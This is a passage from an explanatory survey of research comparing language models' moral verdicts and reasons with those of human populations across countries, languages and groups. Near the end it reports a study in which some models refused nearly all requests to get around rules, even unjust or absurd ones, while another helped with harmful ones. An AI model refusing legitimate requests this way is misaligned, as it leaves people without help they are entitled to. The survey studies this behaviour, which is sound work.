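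Training on human decisions narrowed the gap. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further choices by each person. The best model, Qwen3 14B, predicted 58% of the choices before training and 77% after, about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. With the coin available, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. All four models started flipping the coin only after training. But more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

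Neither accuracy nor the timing of coin flips is a good test of distributional pluralism. If a population splits 60–40, a model that matches the split will predict a random person's answer correctly 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the majority answer will be right 60% of the time. The behaviour that the study criticises therefore scores higher on accuracy. Similarly, if people flipped the coin in a quarter of cases at random, a model that did the same would miss three-quarters of their flips. The fine-tuned models clearly fail to predict when a particular person will flip the coin, but they could still flip it about as often as people do. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the distribution of choices instead of single answers.

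### Near-certain answers in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine's driverless-car crash scenarios allow a similar comparison on a much larger scale. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on these scenarios. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the work to 52 models, testing each on between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios.

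The analysis estimates how much each attribute affects who survives. For species, the effect is the probability of sparing humans minus the probability of sparing pets, averaged over everything else that varies. The effect was about 0.6 for people, who spared the humans roughly 80% of the time, and above 0.9 for GPT-4, which spared them more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 favoured the larger group just as strongly, while people again scored about 0.6. Its preference for saving women was 0.4, compared with 0.1 among people. Many models leaned the same way as people but much more strongly. Others leaned the opposite way on some attributes, such as Claude 3 Opus, which favoured less fit people over fitter ones.

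To summarise the nine effects, bin Ahmad and Takemoto computed the Euclidean distance between a model's effects *m<sub>k</sub>* and people's effects *h<sub>k</sub>*:

*D* = √(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*m<sub>k</sub>* − *h<sub>k</sub>*)²).

The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was closest to people, at a distance of 0.6, and two small Gemma 2 models were furthest, at about 2.0. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). But newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. For example, the distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

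This distance does not distinguish a model that exaggerates people's preference from one that reverses it. If people's effect is 0.2, models at 0.6 and −0.2 are equally far away, though only the second disagrees with people about whom to save. The effects are also averages over many crashes, so a match would not show that a model's answers are split as people's are on any particular crash. The successor study kept the earlier prompts, with their "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels, so the label bias that Oh and Demberg found may have distorted some results, especially for smaller models.

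Models tend towards one answer in the Reddit, kidney and Moral Machine studies. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for models of late 2026.

### Is one model a population?

Asking one model 32 times seems more like asking one person 32 times than like polling 32 people. If so, it is unfair to compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread across a population, and a near-certain model may simply have a view. A person who would always save humans before pets is as predictable as GPT-4, and nobody would blame that person for not reproducing the 80–20 split among humans.

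The analogy with one person is imperfect. A language model learns from text by millions of people, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes models as "best understood as a superposition of personas". If that is right, repeated runs might sample different points of view, but the kidney study found little sign of this. When Dickerson and colleagues showed models 20 of a person's past decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20, most models improved little or got worse. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 examples reached 77%, so the examples contained a usable pattern of individual preferences that the models missed.

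A model could match the split of human answers on every case and still not reproduce how people's answers combine across cases. Suppose 60% of people accept the refusal of the loan, and the same people accept a man's refusal to house his unemployed cousin, while the other 40% reject both. A model that samples each answer independently at 60–40 would accept both refusals in 36% of paired runs, reject both in 16%, and accept only one in 48%, though nobody in the population accepts only one. A researcher who wanted to simulate people would need to check such patterns across questions as well as the split on each one.

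Dickerson and colleagues reply that they did not intend to treat a model as a population. They compare a deployed system's answers with the human distribution because many people will ask it similar questions. This argument is stronger than the objection implies. If 10,000 people in the sister's position each ask a different friend, about 6,000 will hear that refusing is acceptable and 4,000 that it isn't. If they all ask the model, 9,500 will hear the same answer. Minority views would then mostly disappear from the advice people receive, however we describe the model.

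If the model picked its verdicts at random to restore the 60–40 split, two patients with identical claims to a kidney could get opposite recommendations, which would be hard to justify to the one who lost. A matching distribution is more useful for telling a user that roughly six people in ten would agree with her.

### Scoring the views within one answer

A model's answers can also vary less from run to run while each one covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training often has this effect on open-ended questions. The trained model's longer responses combine content that the original model would have spread across several shorter samples. Recording only verdicts would not capture this change, so researchers need to separately measure what each answer contains.

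Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure coverage. With *W*(*x*) again as the set of reasonable views,

coverage = (number of views in *W*(*x*) that the answer represents) / (number of views in *W*(*x*)).

To find out which views exist, the study recruited 1,208 Americans, selected to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote their view on three of 60 questions and voted on statements that others had written. An algorithm grouped participants who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An answer covers a view if the group holding that view gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

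Suppose a reply about the loan mostly defends the sister. Her 60 supporters rate it 4.6 on average, and her 40 critics rate it 3.1. The reply covers one of the two views, so its coverage is 0.5. Its weighted coverage, which counts each view by how many people hold it, is 0.6. The two measures can differ much more. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views, one of them held by about 61% of participants. An answer that represented only that view and another held by about 5% would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a weighted coverage of about 0.66.

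The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that represented exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17, so the answers typically covered more than one view but left out most of them. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.69. On the weighted measure, the models averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 that a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question, so they often failed to satisfy even that group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes it harder to reach an average of 4.

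That cut-off is rather blunt, since a group with an average of 3.9 counts as wholly unrepresented. The score also depends on how the algorithm groups people. If it split the sister's 40 critics into those who stress family loyalty and those who think the brother has reformed, the same reply would cover one of three views instead of one of two.

Coverage does not penalize an answer for adding views that no reasonable person holds. A reply that also defended locking the brother in the cellar could keep its full score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should check both how many views an answer includes and whether each has real support. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the measure to political statements, warns that longer texts could inflate coverage. Comparing answers of similar length would be a sensible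 precaution.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking, which is high enough to narrow down a list of models before a study with people. Another benchmark, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, breaks real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs. If the sister says she thinks she was right to refuse, the model may give her less of the case against her.

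## Comparing models with people across countries, languages and groups

Many of the people in the previous section's comparisons were Americans or Reddit users who write in English. A woman in Rabat who has refused her brother a loan may care more about how Moroccans would judge her. She could ask a model whether she acted acceptably, without naming a country, but its default answer might resemble the views of people in other countries. She could ask what most Moroccans would think, which tests how well the model predicts their views. Or she could ask in Arabic instead of English and see whether the answer changes. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, its default answer could be that she acted acceptably, even if it correctly predicts that most Moroccans would disagree.

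### Whose answers the default response resembles

In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues put about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and politics. Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained further on human feedback were closest to liberals and to wealthy, educated people. People over 65 and widowed people were among those the models matched worst. Overall, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change.

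Durmus and colleagues made a similar comparison between countries later that year, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which supply most of the participants in their studies. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found that models also most resembled people from these societies. The resemblance declined with cultural distance from them. The reported correlation was −0.70, which means distance accounted for about half of the variation in how closely the models matched different populations. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the results hardly changed when the researchers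 used newer models and translated the questions into Spanish.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), placed models on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, whose axes run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. They later extended the study, which now covers five GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They gave each model ten survey questions, and the answers placed all five near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

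In 2026 Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with their 12 models, which came from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, and GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the earlier average of (3.35, 0.50) for GPT models. The exact positions are much less reliable. When the prompt's tone changed from neutral to friendly or combative, Mistral 7B moved by as much as 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Falling in the self-expression half also doesn't show that a model resembles Britain or Sweden, since two small Qwen models fell there with far more secular scores than the other models. The replication therefore supports the general lean towards self-expression, but a claim such as "this model has Dutch values" would need much steadier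 measurements.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that both Chinese and American models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people in their moral judgments, even though the Chinese government requires models built in China to embed socialist values. The study compared ten models from each country with thousands of people from the two countries, using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about which acts can be justified. It scored each person's agreement with each model from −1 to 1, based on which items they rated high and which they rated low. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' agreement with Americans was about 0.30 higher than their agreement with Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. These figures exclude five models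 that refused some items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs.

Americans may be easier to match on the moral foundations questionnaire. The average of the Chinese participants' own ratings was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. This could happen if the Chinese participants differed more from one another, since any single set of answers would then fit them less well. But this can't explain the whole result, because all 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

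### Estimating what a named population believes

A model whose own answers lean American could still contain accurate information about Morocco, and naming the country in the prompt might elicit it. Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country moved a model's answers closer to those of people there, but that the new answers sometimes relied on harmful stereotypes. Tao and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 and later models, naming the country improved the match between the model's answers and people's for 71–81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it made no difference or made the match worse.

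Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge directly in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. They asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, repeating every question ten times, and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people (93,198 in the preprint). According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the main tests used several GPT versions, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the team ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

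The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors also differed between values:

| Value | Direction of the error | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Too high | Western countries in particular |
| Authority | Too high | Western countries |
| Equality | Too low | Most countries, especially less Westernised ones |
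| Purity | Too low | Most countries, especially less Westernised ones |

The total error across the six values was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models did better on countries with more press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, perhaps because people there publish more about what they think.

Zewail and colleagues tested whether the models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations because the questions were in English. They collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and questioned the models in the same local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated these values. The same pattern appeared in data from 63 countries, collected with a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate.

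Another possible explanation, which these checks don't rule out, is that people in different countries use rating scales differently. If Nigerians choose 5 out of 5 more readily than Canadians who hold a value just as strongly, a model that estimated the strength of their convictions perfectly would still underestimate the Nigerian ratings. A second questionnaire would have the same problem. Haslett and colleagues avoided it by standardising each respondent's ratings, so that only the pattern of high and low ratings counted. However, a general difference in scale use would shift all six values in the same direction, so it wouldn't explain why the models erred in opposite directions on care and purity. The participants also answered online, so they may be more educated and internationally connected than their compatriots. If such people's views are closer to those in the training text, the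 models probably look better than they are.

Zewail says in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The results support that advice for studying the moral values of countries such as Morocco, at least with the models tested.

### Why other studies find better agreement

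Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, report much better results with models of the same period. They asked 20 models how acceptable 19 kinds of act are in each of 55 countries, and compared the answers with national averages from the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o. On a smaller set of Pew questions from 39 countries, their correlations were 0.89 and 0.88.

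Some of this success comes from the prompt, which told the model to recall the country's norms on the topic, reason step by step about whether people there would accept the act, and then give a score. The researchers averaged five such scores. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.50 with the same survey when GPT-4o was asked for a numerical rating without these steps.

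The prompt can't be the whole explanation. For Llama 3.3 70B, both papers calculated scores from the probabilities of nearly identical sentences, such as "In Morocco, divorce is always justifiable", yet *EvalMORAAL* reports a correlation of 0.66 and the other paper 0.04. They also treated missing answers differently. The paper with the lower correlation appears to have entered a 0 for everyone who didn't answer, on a scale whose lowest real answer is 1. If 90% of a country's respondents answer 5 and 10% don't answer, the recorded average falls from 5 to 4.5, which makes the country look stricter than it is. *EvalMORAAL* placed non-respondents at the midpoint, which makes strict countries look slightly more lenient.

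The choice of measure matters even more for the contrast with Zewail and colleagues. *EvalMORAAL* calculates one correlation across all country-topic pairs, and much of the variation is between topics, because people nearly everywhere condemn terrorism more than divorce. Suppose people in country A rate divorce 7 and bribery 2, and people in country B rate them 5 and 2. A model that answers 7 and 2 for both countries misses the only difference between them, but its correlation with the survey is still 0.94.

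Models' ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors. In *EvalMORAAL*, the best group of models had an average error of 0.31 in its ratings of homosexuality on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.4 points on the survey's scale from 1 to 10. Zewail and colleagues measured distances between ratings, so they counted such errors in full. The two studies also asked about different things. *EvalMORAAL* covered whether people accept particular acts, while Zewail and colleagues covered how strongly people hold general values.

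The studies agree on the regional pattern. The correlations in *EvalMORAAL* averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions, and were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. GPT-4o could therefore have an overall correlation of 0.89 and still misjudge Moroccans in the way that Zewail and colleagues describe.

Newer models seem to place countries fairly well on the cultural map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. Each model was asked what percentage of a country's population would choose each option on ten World Values Survey questions, rather than for a single answer. The researchers repeated every request ten times and placed the averages on the map. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models generally put it close to its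 most recent surveyed position.

The models were much worse at describing change. Their descriptions of a country tended to be several years out of date, perhaps because training text accumulates over decades. Daryani and colleagues also asked the models about the years of past surveys, going back to about 1999, and compared each country's movement on the map with the movement the models described. The models captured only part of the actual change, and described movement in countries that had changed little. They rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country moves one way and then back. A model that has learned the general drift of many societies towards secular and self-expression values would make these errors. A user who asks what people in a fast-changing country think about divorce may therefore get an outdated answer.

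### Changing the language of the question

When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions, the model's answers did not necessarily become most similar to those of people who speak the target language. A question in Arabic might lead a model to answer more as Arabic speakers would, since they write most Arabic text, but text in a language also includes translations, and some populations publish far less online than others.

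Jin and colleagues (2024) compared models with people using trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident. They adapted dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment, into more than 100 languages and gave them to 19 models. The dilemmas varied the possible victims' species, gender, fitness, social status, age and number. The models' agreement with human preferences varied considerably between languages, so testing a model in English does not show how it will respond in another language. Some of the mismatch may come from the human data, since people chose for themselves whether to take part in the Moral Machine and may not be representative.

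A model's answers can change with the language of the question without moving closer to the answers of people who speak that language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested for this by asking GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 kinds of act are. They used the original questionnaires of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in the languages in which people had answered them. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. They then calculated a score for each country, weighting each language by its share of the interviews there. For Nigeria, the weights were about 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

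The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but this variation did not match the differences between nations. The model agreed most with the local population in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while countries within each group were about as far apart as in the surveys or slightly further apart.

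The pattern depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging in nearly every language, and more harshly than people did. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries, which accounts for most of the convergence. People in nearly all countries reject political violence, but the model's answers on it spread out, reaching the middle of the scale for many countries.

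Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of one error. In one passage, they describe the model as more restrictive on sexual and bioethical questions than people outside the WEIRD countries. Elsewhere they say its answers moved towards those of the WEIRD countries, where the surveys show greater acceptance, which should usually have made it more permissive than people in the other countries. The finding that the model reduced the differences doesn't depend on which passage is right.

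Language alone cannot distinguish many countries. The survey interviews in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico were all in Spanish, so the model gives these countries identical scores. Similarly, if someone in Bogotá and someone in Buenos Aires type the same Spanish question and give no other clue to where they live, the model's probabilities are the same for both.

Translation also brought little benefit for models larger than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When Haslett and colleagues asked the World Values Survey questions in a participant's own language, the similarity between model and participant rose by about 0.04. Telling the model that it had the participant's nationality also added about 0.04. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.30 between Americans and Chinese.

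Prompting a model in another language can even move its answers away from the values of that language's speakers. In *Whose morality do they speak?* (2025), Aksoy gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 to four models in eight languages. Haslett and colleagues note that the models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. If each language brought out its speakers' values, we would expect the opposite for purity, since other studies associate a Western lean with low purity ratings. The woman in Rabat could well get a different verdict if she asked in Arabic, but she would have little reason to think it closer to Moroccan values.

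### When a national average is itself a stereotype

Most of these comparisons represent each country by a single point, usually the average of its citizens' answers. Suppose people in two countries rate the statement "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country" from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well).

| Rating | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
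| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 1.79 |

A model that gives 3 as the average person's rating is correct for both countries. That rating also describes eight in ten people in country A, but only two in ten in country B, where most people would find it badly wrong about themselves. If a developer steers the model to respond as someone from country B and it answers 3 every time, it misrepresents a divided country as one with lukewarm views on loyalty. The Wasserstein distance from the previous section reflects this difference, since it is 0.2 for country A and 1.6 for country B.

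Zewail and colleagues use "stereotype" for estimates that are wrong about a population. But an accurate estimate can also become a stereotype when someone applies it to individuals, as Country B shows. This can happen even when countries have different averages. Suppose the ratings in a third and a fourth country follow bell curves with means of 3.0 and 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in each. If we pick one person at random from each, the one from the country with the higher mean will have the higher rating only about 57% of the time, so nationality would be a poor guide to what either of them thinks.

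Averages also hide differences between groups within a country. In country B, the people who answer 1 might mostly be city dwellers or young people, and those who answer 5 might mostly be villagers or older people. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling models to answer as members of a particular American group did not remove the mismatch with that group's views. Answers from one of the newest models they tested also expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, although Americans were divided about him. Münker (2025) asks in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* whether models represent human values or merely average them, and concludes that they fail to represent the diversity of moral views between cultures.

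A model could match every national average and still get the distribution of answers wrong in every country. To test for distributional pluralism, researchers would have to compare the whole distribution within each country, and preferably within its main regions, religions and age groups. Daryani and colleagues already asked their models for percentages, although the cultural map uses only the averages. Researchers could compare such percentages with the survey's individual answers to check whether a model that correctly places a divided country in the middle of a scale also predicts that hardly anyone there holds a middling view.

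## Comparing the reasons as well as the verdicts

Suppose the sister asks two friends about the loan, and both say she was right to refuse. The first thinks so because her brother would gamble the money away, and the second because he never repaid the last loan. A study that recorded only verdicts would find that the friends agree. But if the brother had quit gambling, only the second friend would still say she was right to refuse.

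| Does he still gamble? | Has he repaid the last loan? | First friend's verdict | Second friend's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Yes | Yes | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| No | No | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| No | Yes | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

A test made up of cases like those in the first and last rows would never reveal the difference, however many cases it had. Likewise, if all we know about a model is that it sided with the sister, we can't predict what it will say once her brother stops gambling, or tell whether its reply would give her the reason that most of her 60 supporters had in mind.

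### How far reasons overlap

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts and reasons on the same cases. They selected 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five areas, and had three people from a pool of five annotate each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's verdict on between 88.3% and 88.9% of items. Four smaller open models matched it on between 78.5% and 85.9%.

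Pairs of annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 0.881, so the best models may look as reliable as another annotator. But the two figures measure different things. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, a pairwise rate of 0.881 means that all three agreed on about 82% of items, and that the average annotator sided with the majority about 94% of the time. (That figure flatters the annotators a little, since each one's vote helps to make the majority.)

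For some items, people and models also chose reasons from a list. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they could tick one or more of ten principles adapted from W. D. Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of ticks, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = (number of principles in both sets) / (number of principles in at least one set).

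If an annotator ticks harm and promise-keeping, and a model ticks harm and respect, they share one of the three principles ticked between them, so the index is 0.33. Items about duties used the same list and a single choice about the status of an excuse. Items about justice had a single choice, such as "deserved" or "not deserved". For single choices, the measure is how often two answers match.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
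|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs: principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties: principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Duties: status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice: type of reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

When a person and a model judge the same everyday wrong, their reasons overlap by 0.350, well below the verdict agreement of almost 0.89, but the reasons of two people overlap by only 0.420. In every row, the overlap between a person and a model is 83% to 89% of the overlap between two people. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that models have strange reasons. The middle column also pools all seven models, so it may not describe the best ones accurately.

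A clearer difference between models and people is that two leading models share far more of their reasons than two people do. This fits the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' rationales.

The models also give "morally wrong" as a reason more often than people do. In one item, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of the time), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The principle people cited most often in these items was promise-keeping (26.9%), which the models cited much less. A model with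 this tendency might tell the sister that gambling is harmful and overlook that she once promised to help.

Some of this difference may come from the form. "Morally wrong" could describe the theft or the excuse, and five annotators with a similar Central European background may have settled on one reading that the models didn't share. The results on justice are harder to interpret, because "not deserved" almost restates the verdict that an expectation is unreasonable. The leading models chose "not deserved" in 46.0% of cases and people in 37.3%, but the models also disagreed with the majority verdict on 12% to 18% of these items. The toll booth example is better evidence, because everyone reached the same verdict on it.

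### Performance and competence

In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that existing tests can't show whether a model is morally competent. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explains in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, that a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations. The first friend is competent in this sense only if the gambling is her real reason.

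Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without the understanding that normally goes with it. Its training text contains most well-known moral test questions and people's discussions of the answers. The second is that many moral and non-moral considerations bear on a choice, and their relevance depends on the context. The third is pluralism, because companies deploy the same model in places with different moral norms.

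To deal with imitation, they propose writing questions that no model has seen and that are likely to draw a wrong answer. One example is an unusual case of artificial insemination in which a child's father is also the child's half-brother. A model that relied on surface resemblance might condemn this case as incest. They also propose repeating each question in different wordings and formats, because these easily change a model's answers.

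For the second obstacle, they suggest changing one detail at a time, with some details morally relevant and others not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week should make no difference. They offer no single test for pluralism, but suggest that an international effort may be needed to write evaluations for particular cultures.

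All of these tests still examine outputs, so a sceptic could rightly say that they measure only more performance. But how much they show about a model's reasons depends heavily on the choice of cases. Only the middle rows of the table about the two friends separate their reasons. If a model changes its verdict when the gambling stops, and keeps it when only the weather changes, we have good evidence that it responds to the gambling, though the evidence can never cover every possible case. Haas and colleagues argue that competence also matters for practical reasons, since it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

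*Blind Refusal* applied this idea to requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and in other cases a refusal was clearly justified. According to Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better. The GPT models would have scored very well on a test made up only of requests that deserved a refusal.

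Another difficulty is that most test cases have already had the irrelevant facts removed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in *Discerning What Matters* to find out how much this helps models. Six models and a group of laypeople wrote analyses of 12 short cases. Other people then compared the analyses in pairs and judged, for example, which one better identified the morally important features. On cases from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of five questions, and several did better.

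The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words such as "steal". This time three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at finding the important features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. Its log-odds score of −0.35 means raters would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 41% of the time.

The experiments were small, and the team had picked the best human answer to each case, which raised the standard for the models. Lazar describes a later test on 1,000 cases, discussed above, in which distractions barely changed the features that models picked out. He concludes that models may have solved this task for short written cases, but says the test may be too easy. The test also compares each model's answer with its own answer to the same case without distractions, so a model that overlooked the sister's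 promise both times could still do well.

### Reasonable answers instead of right ones

Most research has not looked at reasons this closely. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities.

| What the papers did | Number out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Tested verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
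| Asked models for justifications | 33 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether models could adopt a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 |
| Tested whether models notice that they need more information | 3 |
| Checked whether the stated justification really produced the verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues object to the reference answers on philosophical grounds. They argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, so a model has no established truth to match. Pooling people's judgements doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on the rule used to combine them and can be inconsistent, as in the case of the three judges.

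They propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society ask each other to be. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Other people can then predict how it will respond to different considerations, which makes it easier to cooperate with.

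This proposal would stop researchers from marking the 40 people who fault the sister as simply wrong. But somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, as with the Overton window. Lazar notes that a libertarian who bases all of morality on selfish non-interference would count as reasonable under his approach. He thinks we can accept this in an ordinary person, but wonders whether a far more powerful AI should meet a higher standard.

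Reasonableness is also different from pluralism. A model that always sides with the sister, gives good reasons and does the same in similar cases would meet all four conditions, but it would never show users the other side. Conversely, a model that matched the 60–40 split by giving different verdicts in different runs would fail to treat like cases alike. Snoswell and colleagues partly address this by also asking that models be steerable within reasonable limits. A developer who wanted Overton pluralism would still have to make it a separate requirement.

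### Scoring a moral analysis

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to grade reasons rather than verdicts. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios in which a model either advises a person or has to act on its own. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy (53 in total) wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet. A second expert reviewed each list and could edit it. The final lists contain 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each scenario.

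Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). An answer is meant to score 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. The following four criteria for the loan are invented, and a real list would be much longer.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers whether the money would feed the gambling | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
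| Considers what the sister owes her brother | +2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Suggests help other than cash | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Advises her to lie about her savings | −2 | No | 2 of 2 |

The answer earns 6 points out of 8, or 75 out of 100. The list includes no verdict, so answers for and against the sister can both score well. An answer also earns points for not giving harmful advice, so a blank answer would score about 10 out of 100 under the benchmark's overall mix of weights.

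Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether each answer meets each criterion. On a sample that two experts had also marked, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) was at least 76 out of 100 for every group of answers. The model's marks are accurate enough to compare averages, but individual marks will quite often be wrong.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the reasoning that models write before they answer. The 14 models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The text of the paper gives 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match the figures it lists for the individual models.) Scores did not correlate with results in mathematics or coding, and the largest model in a family was often not the best. Longer reasoning is more likely to meet a criterion,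 so the team also calculated a score corrected for length. On that score, most of the largest models did better than the smaller models in their families.

A separate set of 150 scenarios tests a form of steerable pluralism, by asking models to reason within one of five moral theories.

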